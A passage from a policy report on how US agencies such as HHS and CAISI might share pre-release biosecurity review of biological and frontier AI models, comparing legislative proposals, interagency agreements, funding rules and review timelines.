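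By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not say how many covered biology. The agreements might cover a few biological models, since Google DeepMind also makes AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But CAISI's announcement refers only to frontier AI, and many developers of biological models, including the Arc Institute, are not among the five companies.

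The public has since had even less information. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that Commerce had removed its web page about the new agreements in May without explanation, and that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. Transformer's sources said the testing continued. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing.

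HHS could still receive unpublished results through TRAINS. But virologists outside government can't check whether CAISI chose sensible tasks, and a university developing a protein model can't learn from CAISI's methods.

### Tests built by outside companies

CAISI also pays or works with companies that have the specialists it lacks. Its agreement with Signature Science, a Texas consulting firm, is the clearest sign that it has considered testing biological models. Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI had selected it to develop benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities and safety, and expected the work to cover both general-purpose models and specialised chemical or biological ones.

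The agreement is a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for work CAISI may order later but doesn't oblige it to order any. Orders can total up to $3 million. Spending the full amount would be a serious commitment for CAISI, whose budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. Neither side appears to have said publicly how much CAISI has ordered, or whether any of it involved a biological model.

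Signature Science offers uplift studies with novices and red-teaming by experts in biological threats. Both methods work best on a model that can answer questions, so they would suit a language model better than Evo 2.

CAISI's partnership with Scale AI has produced a finished test, DualChem, but it covers chemistry, not biology. The two develop tests together under a cooperative research agreement signed in February 2025. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could then have Scale run the tests and decide whether to send the results to the government. This would save public money, but a developer might withhold an alarming result.

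Chemists and other experts wrote DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale is keeping the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. A biological version would need the same protection, and more care over who could read the questions, since a list of the tasks that experts find most worrying might help an attacker.

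DualChem also provides some evidence for keeping human experts in charge of judging hazards. FedScoop reported that the roughly 30 models Scale tested often disagreed with experts about how serious a dual-use question was. Scale expected the models to refuse more often when they rated a request as high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such pattern. An agency that used a language model to sort biological requests by severity could therefore get poor answers, at least if no experts checked them.

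Scale's head of policy said the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, but the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. So a biological DualChem is feasible, but the offer does not specify who in government would do the analysis.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a more formal route for showing models to the government, but only for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the order, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments must lead the work of creating a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and setting a threshold. The director of the NSA then consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

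A developer can ask whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of early access and help choose the trusted partners who see the model next. The test is about hacking. Commerce is only consulted on the scheme's design, through NIST, and HHS is not named, though the lead departments could invite it because they may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

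A protein model would fall outside the scheme, but a language model that was good at both hacking and biology might qualify because of its hacking ability. Biosecurity staff could then try to use the same 30 days, if the agreement with the developer allowed it.

Thirty days is enough to run a benchmark, but not a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which lasted eight weeks, not counting preparation or analysis. HHS and CAISI would need to prepare their biological tests before receiving a model and rely on older trials for evidence about what novices can do in a laboratory.

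The order left the details to a framework, and officials may have added biology there. The framework was completed in August, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. It remained unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Without the text, nobody outside the process can tell whether it covers biology. The September accord between Trump and six companies mentions biosecurity, but in it the companies agreed to monitor their own models.

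The government has also restricted access to models, even though the order's terms are voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such steps amount to licensing.

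Conner's organisation criticises the administration, and others could reasonably object that OpenAI agreed to the request. But the Anthropic case is hard to describe as voluntary, so a developer has less control over its own release in practice than under the terms of the order, at least when officials are worried about hacking. It is unknown whether officials would act the same way over a biological model.

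CAISI seems to have had little influence on these decisions. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the controls took effect, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the outcome depended mainly on a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Similarly, the White House could make decisions without HHS and CAISI even if the two divided the technical work of a joint review sensibly.

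### The British arrangement

The United Kingdom also separates AI testing from much of its public biosecurity work. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and employs its own chemical and biological specialists, so it can design a biological test without waiting for a health agency. Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press put its budget at about eight times CAISI's.

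Like CAISI, the institute can't order a developer to change or withhold a model. But Transformer judged it more influential than CAISI because it works closely with other agencies, contributes to regulation, and has a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister. The two organizations have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. CAISI could therefore ask the institute about biological tests, although the institute couldn't tell HHS what is in the American stockpile.

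*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes a second body, which the British government announced in October 2026. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will work alongside the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which together cover human disease, animal and plant disease, and defence research. A joint review would need a similar mix of expertise.

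The lab's first job, though, is to use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The announcement gives it no role in testing models for misuse or approving their release. The AI Security Institute remains the main government tester, and developers still decide whether to release their models.

The lab might still help the testers indirectly, because its staff will learn what current models can do in real biological work. But it would be an awkward choice if ministers later wanted an independent judge of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because the two companies have committed up to two-thirds of its launch funding. Together they are contributing up to £200 million in computing, model access and technical support, while the government is providing £100 million.

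## Who has proposed which division of labour?

Members of Congress and outside researchers have proposed several ways to divide this work, none of which has become law. Seven are specific enough to compare. Most of the seven would put one agency in the lead and either leave HHS out or direct the lead agency to seek its advice. None would have HHS judge the hazard while a separate agency tests the model.

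Two U.S. Senate bills would put HHS in the lead. The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (S. 2399, 2023) would have required ASPR to assess whether people could use AI to develop new pathogens or biological weapons. The *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (S. 501, 2025) would require HHS to write a strategy for dealing with such misuse.

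Three plans from outside government favour CAISI. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Jassi Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let CAISI define which biological models need oversight. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI test biological design tools, which are biological models that can generate new sequences or predict their functions. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would go further and turn CAISI into a regulator.

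The other two bills name different lead agencies. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would direct the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created a new review office in the Commerce Department, separate from NIST and CAISI.

| Plan | Who judges the hazard? | Who tests? | Who decides on release? | Must developers take part? |
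| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 2399 | ASPR | Nobody named | The developer | No |
| S. 501 | HHS, in a general strategy | Nobody named | The developer | No |
| Pannu | CAISI, by defining dangerous capabilities | CAISI would develop the methods | The developer, possibly within binding standards | Possibly, for a narrow set of models |
| CSIS | CAISI, with help from TRAINS | CAISI, with help from TRAINS | The developer | No duty in its main recommendations |
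| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | CAISI, after consulting HHS and others | Developers, with CAISI auditing and running its own tests | The developer, within CAISI's binding rules | Yes, above set thresholds |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | The developer, once it has cooperated | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
| S. 5616 | The new office, coordinating with HHS and others | Developers, using the office's evaluation | The office could prohibit release | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |

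### HHS in the lead

Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd introduced S. 2399 in July 2023. It would have amended the law that sets out ASPR's duties, requiring ASPR to assess whether AI, including open-source models and language models, could help someone develop new pathogens or chemical or biological weapons, deliberately or by accident. It would also have allowed, but not required, ASPR to monitor catastrophic biological risks and summarise its findings in the National Health Security Strategy. HHS publishes that strategy every four years, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

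The bill gave ASPR no power to obtain a model, no partner to test one and no extra money. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' summary of the House version lists further duties, such as identifying dangerous capability thresholds and assessing safeguards, but the Senate text contains neither. No committee met to amend and vote on the House version, and both versions expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

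The strategy bill began as a companion to S. 2399, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Want Assessment of AI-Created Biosecurity Threats*. Budd and Markey reintroduced it in February 2025 as S. 501. HHS would have 180 days to send Congress a strategy covering at least the misuse of AI to develop biological weapons and to design viruses or bacteria that resist treatment. The strategy would set out HHS's responsibilities, ways to measure success, and gaps in public health capabilities.

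S. 501 would require HHS to consult AI experts and companies that make vaccines and treatments. The bill mostly concerns preparing for an attack, and it doesn't name CAISI or any other evaluator. The strategy could lead to a review of an individual model only if HHS chose to propose one. The bill had received no markup or floor vote by August 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

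The best argument for putting HHS in charge is that it can respond to a dangerous model even when nobody can stop its release. If a public model made it easier to design a virus that resists a stockpiled drug, ASPR could fund a different drug, while CAISI could only report the problem. ASPR's assessment would therefore be useful even for foreign models and models that people have already downloaded.

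But ASPR would first have to know what the model can do. Without a testing partner, it would rely on what developers publish, which is very little for biological models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of about 370 biological foundation models, which are broad models that scientists can adapt to many tasks. Fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented any safeguards, and the review counted evaluations as safeguards.

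A single clause requiring CAISI to test models at ASPR's request would have filled this gap and brought S. 2399 close to a joint review. The bill's sponsors evidently wanted HHS to pay attention to AI, but they may not have considered how the department would get the evidence.

### CAISI in the lead

In testimony on 17 December 2025, Pannu, a doctor and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, asked Congress to give CAISI authority to define "capabilities of concern" for the few biological models that could endanger society, and enough staff to revise the definitions at least every six months. CAISI would also develop methods for evaluating these models before development and before release.

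Under her plan, the results would trigger safety standards. In her example, the developer of a future model that could design many kinds of working virus might have to keep the model's code or weights private. She said CAISI had begun testing language models for help with biological threats, but biological models and automated research systems had received less attention.

Pannu would have HHS separately oversee what researchers make with the models. NIH's safety rules assume that a researcher chooses each genetic change, and they base an experiment's required precautions on those choices. But a generative model can propose a design with changes that no person chose. Pannu wants NIH to specify when a human biosafety expert must review such a design.

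Pannu therefore divides the work by stage. CAISI would examine the model, and NIH would oversee the organisms that scientists build from its designs. Neither agency would have to wait for the other. However, CAISI would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and that requires knowledge of pathogens and countermeasures that HHS has. Pannu also mentions a National Academies workshop that called for an authoritative working group to set tiers of oversight. HHS could contribute its knowledge through such a group, though she doesn't propose HHS as a member.

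CSIS published its plan in August 2025. It could start sooner than Pannu's because CAISI can test public models without new powers. Under the plan, CAISI would lead testing of biological design tools, using the TRAINS taskforce and its partner institutes abroad. The tests would explicitly include non-commercial tools, an important addition to CAISI's usual work.

CSIS's main recommendations don't mention a role for HHS in these tests, so HHS's influence would come mainly through NIH's membership of TRAINS. The plan also depends on funding for NIST and CAISI. CSIS warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened both, and it asked Congress to fund them in proportion to their responsibilities.

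Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose the strongest version of a CAISI-led system. Developers would have to test qualifying models before release, keep the results, and test again after major updates. CAISI could define the risk thresholds, run its own evaluations, audit the developers' work and fine those that failed to comply. Its biological rules would address whether a model can:

- produce usable instructions for making or modifying a pathogen
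- help people without training past the practical difficulties of laboratory work
- improve a pathogen's virulence, delivery or ability to escape immunity
- get round existing biosafety and biosecurity controls

CAISI would consult experts at HHS, the Defense Department and the national laboratories when writing these rules. HHS would therefore advise on the general requirements but have no defined role in judging individual models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want a "fusion cell" inside CAISI, where specialists from HHS and other agencies would work alongside the evaluators and share information quickly. This could lead to joint assessments in practice, but the plan doesn't specify whose view of the hazard would prevail if the specialists disagreed.

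CAISI's main advantage is that it already has evaluators and working relationships with leading developers. Putting the people who understand the models in charge also makes sense, because the models change much faster than the pathogens. A developer would deal with one government office, and CAISI could use the same methods to compare a biological model with a language model operating biological software.

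One reply is that this experience transfers poorly, because CAISI's relationships are mostly with companies that make language models, and legal authority wouldn't supply the virologists it needs. Regulation could also damage those relationships. Companies now lend CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, and they might share less if the results could lead to a fine. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would give CAISI legal powers so that it no longer depended on goodwill, and would offer tax credits and some protection from liability to companies that exceed the minimum. It is hard to predict whether companies would stay as open as they are now.

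### The Energy Department in the lead

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and, on request, provide the code, training data and model weights. Anyone who refused, or released a system without cooperating, would be fined at least $1 million a day. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* noted that President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety when the bill was introduced.

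The programme would offer classified testing, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. It would also arrange independent assessments where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks testers identified. But the bill gives the department no power to block a release because of test results, so a developer that had handed over everything requested could release the system even after an alarming report.

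The bill doesn't mention HHS or biology. The programme would study several kinds of incident, including "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, which would presumably cover help with a biological weapon. It would also study loss of control over an AI system and serious harm to civil liberties or labour markets, so testers would have to divide their time between biology and very different subjects. The bill had not reached a markup by August 2026. If it passed, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

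The case for the Energy Department is that its laboratories can test a model in a secure room and then check some of its predictions with physical experiments. Pannu told the subcommittee that the government had awarded Ginkgo Bioworks a $47 million contract to build a fully automated microbiology laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Evaluators could use it to test whether a model's designs for harmless microbes work, which a computer benchmark can't establish.

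The department would sometimes be reviewing its own partners' work, because it also promotes biological AI and is now paying for research that will feed open cell models. Its scientists also don't manage the stockpile or negotiate with vaccine manufacturers. Both problems are reasons to add HHS to the programme, which the bill's sponsors could do with a short amendment. A more basic problem is that the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. The money would presumably have to come from existing laboratory projects.

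### A new review office

S. 5616 was the only one of the four bills that would have brought HHS and AI evaluators together by law. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it died without a markup. Senator Maggie Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, presented it as the first legislation devoted solely to extreme national security risks from AI: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

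The new office would first have designed an evaluation in coordination with HHS, Energy, Homeland Security and five other named bodies. A developer would then have used it to test its own model before release. Finally, the office would have reviewed the model, and according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, it could have prohibited deployment.

HHS would have helped design the test in the first step, and each named body, including HHS, would have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. This would have given HHS more than a consulting role. But the bill didn't reserve the hazard assessment for HHS, and it left HHS off the list of agencies that would help set standards for red-teaming. One borrowed employee might also have found it hard to speak for ASPR, NIH and the CDC at once.

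A new office could be more independent than any existing agency because it wouldn't fund biological research as HHS does, build models as Energy does, or rely on developers' goodwill as CAISI does. A Senate-confirmed under secretary would run it, making one official answerable for the result.

One objection is that Congress would be creating a second AI testing body in a department that already has one. The new office would have had up to 180 days to open and a year to design its evaluation, while competing with CAISI for the same few specialists. It would be simpler to apply the bill's coordination and staffing rules to CAISI. That would probably give HHS most of the same benefit, though CAISI would still need a law before it could stop a release.

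The European Commission has proposed something closer to the joint review. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, its draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would have a biosecurity advisory group monitor biological AI models throughout their use. If the group suspected that a model posed a "biological systemic risk", it could alert EU institutions and, where relevant, pass the case to the officials who enforce the EU's AI law. Biosecurity experts could therefore start a case without running the AI regulator. An American version could let ASPR ask for a CAISI evaluation and require CAISI to reply.

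### What developers would learn from the government

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials and members of Congress, argued in July 2026 that government and developers should share information with each other. Most of the seven plans focus on what developers should tell the government. The formal report in S. 2938 is an exception, but a developer would receive it only after building the system.

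Advice could be more useful if it came before training. If ASPR explained in general terms why a certain kind of viral data was dangerous, a university group could leave that data out of training. If the same advice came afterward, the group might have to pay to train the model again. The government would have to be careful about how much it revealed, because some of the reasons would be classified.

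Two-way sharing could work under any of the proposed lead agencies. But it strengthens the case for direct contact between HHS and developers, because HHS has much of the information that a biologist building a model would want. If HHS only commented on CAISI's rules, a developer might never hear from the people who understood the hazard.

### Which models would the rules cover?

S. 2938 and S. 5616 both apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training Evo 2 took about 2% of that, so neither bill would have covered it. S. 5616 expressly includes models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", but because the same threshold applies to them, this clause would have had little or no effect on the specialised models it seems to describe.

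State law has a similar gap. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans that cover biological weapons, and both laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. A university laboratory with a protein model would almost certainly fall below it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call these state laws the only mandatory AI safety obligations in the United States.

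One practical advantage of a computing threshold is that developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed it. Pannu instead proposes defining coverage by what a model can do. This would include a small model with a dangerous speciality and exclude a large harmless one, but someone would have to test each model, or at least examine its training data, to find out which it is. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would combine the two approaches by allowing CAISI to regulate models below the general computing threshold if they had biological training data or particular biological capabilities.

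The plans also differ in how quickly officials could correct a bad definition. Pannu wants CAISI to revise its list at least every six months. Under S. 5616, the Commerce Secretary would have sent Congress any recommended changes at least every two years. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition at any time, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Biological models are improving too quickly for the last method to work well, unless the original definition is unusually good.

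The government might be able to require some information without any of these laws. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend surveying leading AI developers about their models' biological capabilities, safeguards and test results under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. ASPR could use the answers in a hazard assessment, but officials would have to extend the survey to cover universities and non-profit institutes.

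### Would mandatory review slow useful research?

The main objection to compulsory review is that it would delay many harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones. Biological models help scientists interpret mutations and design medicines, so delays can also lead to deaths. Large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than a university group whose funding runs out in a year. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues favour mandatory requirements but accept that they may stifle innovation and put the country at a disadvantage.

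Another worry is that a limited rule will lead to broader regulation. Chemical Facility Security News argued that the penalties in S. 2938 would make it regulation in effect, even though the bill gives the Energy Department no formal power to regulate, and that active regulation would be certain to follow. That prediction is too confident, but the bill offers some support for it by requiring the department to send Congress, within 360 days, recommendations on licensing, certification and a permanent system of oversight.

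Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, only through a web server that let researchers submit queries but not run or adapt the model themselves. After heavy criticism from scientists, it released the code and made the weights available on request for non-commercial research. The dispute was about limits on access, not testing. A month's wait for a test would be a nuisance, but a rule against sharing the weights could prevent some research altogether.

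Pannu answers the objection by keeping the set of covered models small. If one team needed 30 days for each model, it would take about 30 years to review all 370 in Epoch AI's review, but about seven months to review only those with worrying capabilities if they made up 2% of the total. Both the 30 days and the 2% are invented, but any realistic figures would lead to the same conclusion.

Pannu also argues that clear standards would help innovation, because researchers could pursue ambitious projects without fear of accidentally causing harm. This is plausible for a cautious laboratory that currently has nobody to ask, but less convincing for the many developers who publish without any safety assessment and don't seem to feel held back.

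Even under a narrow rule, someone has to sort the models, and slow sorting could delay the harmless ones too. One solution would be a short questionnaire about training data and intended use, which ASPR and CAISI could write together. After a set deadline, the developer could go ahead unless officials had asked for a full review. Most university groups would then wait a few days, and HHS could focus on models such as the immune-escape predictor, where a delay might be justified.

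## What would an agreement between the agencies have to settle?

HHS and the Commerce Department would probably set up a joint review through a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between agencies on who does what. The clauses discussed here are examples drawn from general administrative law and two programmes that federal agencies already share.

### What a memorandum can and cannot do

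A memorandum can divide up work that the agencies already have the power to do. CAISI can test a model that a developer offers, and HHS can assess biological threats. The two could agree, without a new law, to do these jobs in a set order and by set dates, and to share what they find.

Two agencies can't give themselves power over anyone else by signing an agreement with each other. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, completed a memorandum with the Agriculture Department and the Environmental Protection Agency on sharing information about genetically engineered plants. That memorandum, FDA's *MOU 225-11-0001*, creates no rights that a court could enforce and applies to nobody outside the three agencies. A similar memorandum between HHS and Commerce would impose no duty on the Arc Institute or a university. If a developer refused to hand over a model, the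 agencies could only ask again or wait for the developer to publish it.

NIH could use its grant conditions to require the university to undergo a review, and the memorandum could commit CAISI to testing the models that NIH refers to it. Agencies could also offer incentives, such as the priority access to federal testbeds that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest for organisations that carry out independent audits and thorough red-teaming. That access might appeal to a university with little computing power.

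The promises between the agencies are weak too. FDA's 2023 memorandum with the CDC office that regulates dangerous pathogens (*MOU 225-08-8002*) allows either side to leave on 60 days' notice, and both keep full authority over their own programmes. If HHS promised CAISI to wait for test results before warning the public about a model, it could still legally issue the warning early. That freedom would be useful in an emergency, but a developer who had relied on the promise could do nothing about an early warning.

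### Paying for the work

Neither FDA memorandum moves any money, and both require a separate agreement for any transfer. Agencies often use the Economy Act for this. Under the U.S. Code's *31 USC 1535*, one agency may order goods or services from another if:

- it has the money available
- the head of the ordering agency or unit decides that the order is in the government's best interest
- the other agency can supply the work, or get it by contract
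- the head of the agency decides that a company couldn't provide it as conveniently or cheaply under contract

The fourth condition would be the hardest for HHS to meet, because it would have to explain why it was paying CAISI instead of a company like Signature Science. For a simple benchmark, the company might well be cheaper. HHS would have a better case if the test were classified, or if the developer would share the model only with CAISI. The third condition gives HHS some flexibility, because CAISI could accept the order and hire Signature Science to do part of the work.

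The agencies' lawyers would first have to check whether a more specific law covers the arrangement, because the Economy Act applies only where none does, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *The Economy Act* (2026). They would also have to set a price that covers the supplier's full costs, including overheads, without giving it a profit, as required by the Commerce Department's guidance, *Economy Act Agreements for Providing Goods or Services*.

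Suppose a review costs CAISI $400,000 in staff time and computing and $100,000 in overheads. CAISI would have to charge HHS $500,000, and twenty such reviews would cost $10 million, as much as CAISI's whole annual budget. The per-review figures are invented, but they show why the agencies should settle funding before they decide how many models to cover. Without a funding clause, each agency would pay for the work from its own budget and would probably put it off whenever its own priorities became urgent.

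HHS would have to describe the tests it wanted CAISI to run, and couldn't give it a lump sum to spend on whatever models appeared. The Department of Labor's rules on such orders require a binding written agreement for specific goods or services that meet an existing need, and a purpose that the law authorises. HHS also couldn't use the order to obtain a power to inspect models, because CAISI has no such power.

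### How the CDC and the Agriculture Department share a programme

HHS has long shared biosecurity work with the Agriculture Department through the select agent programme. By law, the CDC is responsible for pathogens that threaten people, and the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) for those that threaten animals and plants. They share responsibility for pathogens that threaten both.

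According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, an FBI unit assesses everyone who asks to work with the pathogens covered by the programme, which then uses the results to decide who gets access. In a joint review, CAISI would similarly hand its results to HHS, though a test score would need more explanation than the result of an FBI check.

*High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the programme. Both agencies own laboratories that the programme regulates, so in 2012 they signed a memorandum that APHIS would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories. They amended it in March 2015 to have the CDC lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's laboratories, but APHIS still led at least three of those inspections before the end of the year. APHIS officials told GAO that they had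 overlooked the amendment, and neither agency had a process for checking that staff followed it.

To remedy this, the agencies wrote a joint procedure in December 2017, according to GAO's web page for *High-Containment Laboratories*. They now meet every two weeks to schedule inspections, and they check who is leading each one before and after it takes place. HHS and CAISI would need a similar check if, for example, they agreed that NIH staff would not assess models that NIH had funded.

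Changing which agency leads a review may not remove a conflict of interest. GAO found that CDC inspectors still took part in APHIS-led inspections of the CDC's own laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens, and some APHIS inspectors depended on them. CAISI could similarly depend on HHS if HHS stepped back from a review but employed all the available virologists. The agreement could avoid this by naming a national laboratory to supply biologists instead.

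The two agencies also hired and trained staff separately. APHIS, the smaller partner, had relied mostly on the CDC for training, which a senior APHIS official said had not explicitly covered the needs of animal inspections. By 2020 the programme had a joint course for new inspectors, and GAO has since closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. The arrangement was workable, but the agencies fixed these problems only after an outside audit.

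### How three agencies divide biotechnology products

The Coordinated Framework, a White House policy from 1986, divides the regulation of genetically engineered products among the Agriculture Department, EPA and FDA. It relies on existing laws, so it is a closer match for a memorandum between HHS and Commerce. A corn plant that makes its own insecticide can come under all three agencies. The Agriculture Department considers whether the plant could harm other plants, EPA regulates the insecticide, and FDA is responsible for the corn's safety as food.

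GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) found that the Agriculture Department, EPA and FDA routinely coordinated much of their work. When an unapproved type of corn called Event 32 got out, they issued a joint statement in which each agency reported its own finding. The Agriculture Department found no plant pest or environmental concern, EPA found that the insecticide matched one it had already approved, and FDA found no food safety concern. HHS and CAISI could write their reports the same way, with CAISI signing the test findings and HHS signing the hazard assessment.

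GAO also found two gaps, one of which was that the Agriculture Department and FDA had no formal way to share information about field trials. The Agriculture Department reviewed every application for a trial, and FDA offered early safety evaluations of new proteins that might get into food from those trials, but FDA learned of the trials from developers. The two agencies closed this gap with the 2011 memorandum.

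The second gap, which was harder to close, was that no agency ran a coordinated programme to watch for unexpected effects after a crop went on sale. GAO recommended one, but each agency doubted that it was needed. The Agriculture Department said its rules limited it to crops that might be plant pests, EPA said that insecticide-producing crops needed no further monitoring, and FDA said the same of food. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. An AI agreement that ended when the developer released the model would leave a similar gap, because users can retrain a public model.

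Conditional approvals can be hard to enforce. EPA had approved StarLink corn for animal feed but not for human food, and in 2000 it turned up in the human food supply. EPA then stopped granting such split approvals. If HHS and CAISI concluded that a model was safe only in the hands of vaccine researchers, they would similarly struggle to restrict it to those researchers once anyone could download the weights.

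### Which models, and whose test?

The agreement would first have to define which models trigger a review. Without a definition, CAISI might test only the models that developers offered, and HHS might never hear of the ones that would concern it most. The agencies could base the definition on training data or expected capabilities, and let either agency refer a model that falls outside it.

The agencies would also need a way to find out about models. In 2002 the Agriculture Department agreed to send EPA a list each year of the herbicide-tolerant plants in field trials, so that EPA would know about them in advance. NIH could likewise send CAISI a list of the projects it funds that will train a biological model. An annual list would be too slow for AI, but a monthly one would take little effort.

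Developers need to know whom to ask. The National Law Review reported that people were still calling for clearer rules and better coordination after the White House requested comments on the Coordinated Framework in December 2022, 36 years after the policy began. EPA and its partners planned to test a web tool that would tell developers of modified microbes which agency might regulate their product. HHS and CAISI could start with a single email address. Without one, a university might get two different answers, or assume that the other agency had already cleared its model.

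The agreement should also say who has the final word on each part of the test, presumably HHS on the threat and CAISI on the procedure. Otherwise, CAISI might test what is easiest to measure, or HHS might keep adding tasks after testing has begun.

### Access to the model and its data

The agreement would have to specify what kind of access evaluators get, or CAISI might plan a test that it couldn't run. A developer might, for example, let evaluators send queries to a model on the developer's computers, or give them the weights. Queries may be enough to measure how well a model predicts immune escape, but evaluators would usually need the weights to find out whether further training would restore a missing ability.

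A cautious developer could reasonably refuse to share its model's weights unless the agreement specified where the agencies would keep them, who could use them and when the agencies would delete them. Under the 2011 memorandum, the participating agencies exchange updated lists each year of the staff who may see confidential information. EPA also bars the other agencies' contractors from its data. HHS and CAISI shouldn't copy that rule without an exception for the national laboratories, because contractors run nearly all of them.

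Sharing company data between departments can also be illegal. Federal law prohibits FDA from sharing certain trade secrets outside HHS, with very limited exceptions. Under the 2011 memorandum, if another agency asks for such information, FDA checks whether it is a trade secret. If it is, FDA can see whether the law permits sharing a masked or aggregated version, or whether the company will consent in writing. CAISI could avoid a similar problem by asking the developer, before testing, for permission to share both the model and the results with HHS. Otherwise, it might get alarming results and be unable to share them with the people who could assess the danger.

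The data clause should also cover later uses. Under the 2023 memorandum, the CDC office may use what FDA tells it only to decide whether to exempt an experimental product from the pathogen rules. That limit would be too narrow for a joint review, because HHS might want the same results a year later when choosing which vaccines to fund. But developers should hear about such uses in advance. EPA gave public notice that it would share companies' confidential pesticide data with HHS and the Agriculture Department, and CAISI could give similar notice.

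### Disagreement and renewal

In their memorandum, FDA and the CDC office agreed to settle disputes by working "in good faith". The side with the complaint sends written notice and proposes a solution, but the memorandum has no rule for what happens if the two still disagree. This is probably good enough for an agreement that mostly concerns whether FDA has allowed a particular trial to go ahead, but it would work poorly for a dispute about whether a model could help start a pandemic.

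HHS and CAISI could name two senior officials to take over any dispute still unresolved by a fixed date. If the officials couldn't agree either, the developer would receive both views with the reasons for each. The agreement could also give one agency a veto, but a memorandum is a weak basis for one. Without a clause for settling disputes, the review might stall, and the developer could release the model while the agencies were still arguing.

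The agreement also needs an end date, because its definitions and contacts would go out of date if nobody had to renew it. The 2011 memorandum was to last ten years and the 2023 one lasts five, both of which seem too long for AI. Two years would be more sensible, with the list of worrying capabilities in an annex that officials could update every six months. Because people move on, the agreement should identify contacts by their posts rather than their names. Even when the agencies signed the 2011 memorandum, one of the Agriculture Department's two liaison officers was still "TBD".

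### A 30-day example

The agencies would have to agree on deadlines that fit together, because each stage of a joint review depends on the one before. FDA and the CDC office did this for exemption decisions. The office has 14 calendar days to decide, so FDA agreed to answer its first question within three business days.

Suppose the agencies promise a developer an answer in 30 calendar days, the length of the early-access window in Executive Order 14409. They allow 3 days for intake, 12 for testing, 5 for the hazard assessment, 5 for resolving disagreements and 5 for the developer's reply. Suppose also that the evaluators get a working copy of the model at the end of day 10 instead of day 3. The table shows the original plan and three ways to handle the seven-day delay.

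| Stage | Model on time | Cut testing | Cut the final stages | Move the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | Days 1–3 | Days 1–10 | Days 1–10 | Days 1–10 |
| Testing | Days 4–15 | Days 11–15 | Days 11–22 | Days 11–22 |
| Hazard assessment | Days 16–20 | Days 16–20 | Days 23–27 | Days 23–27 |
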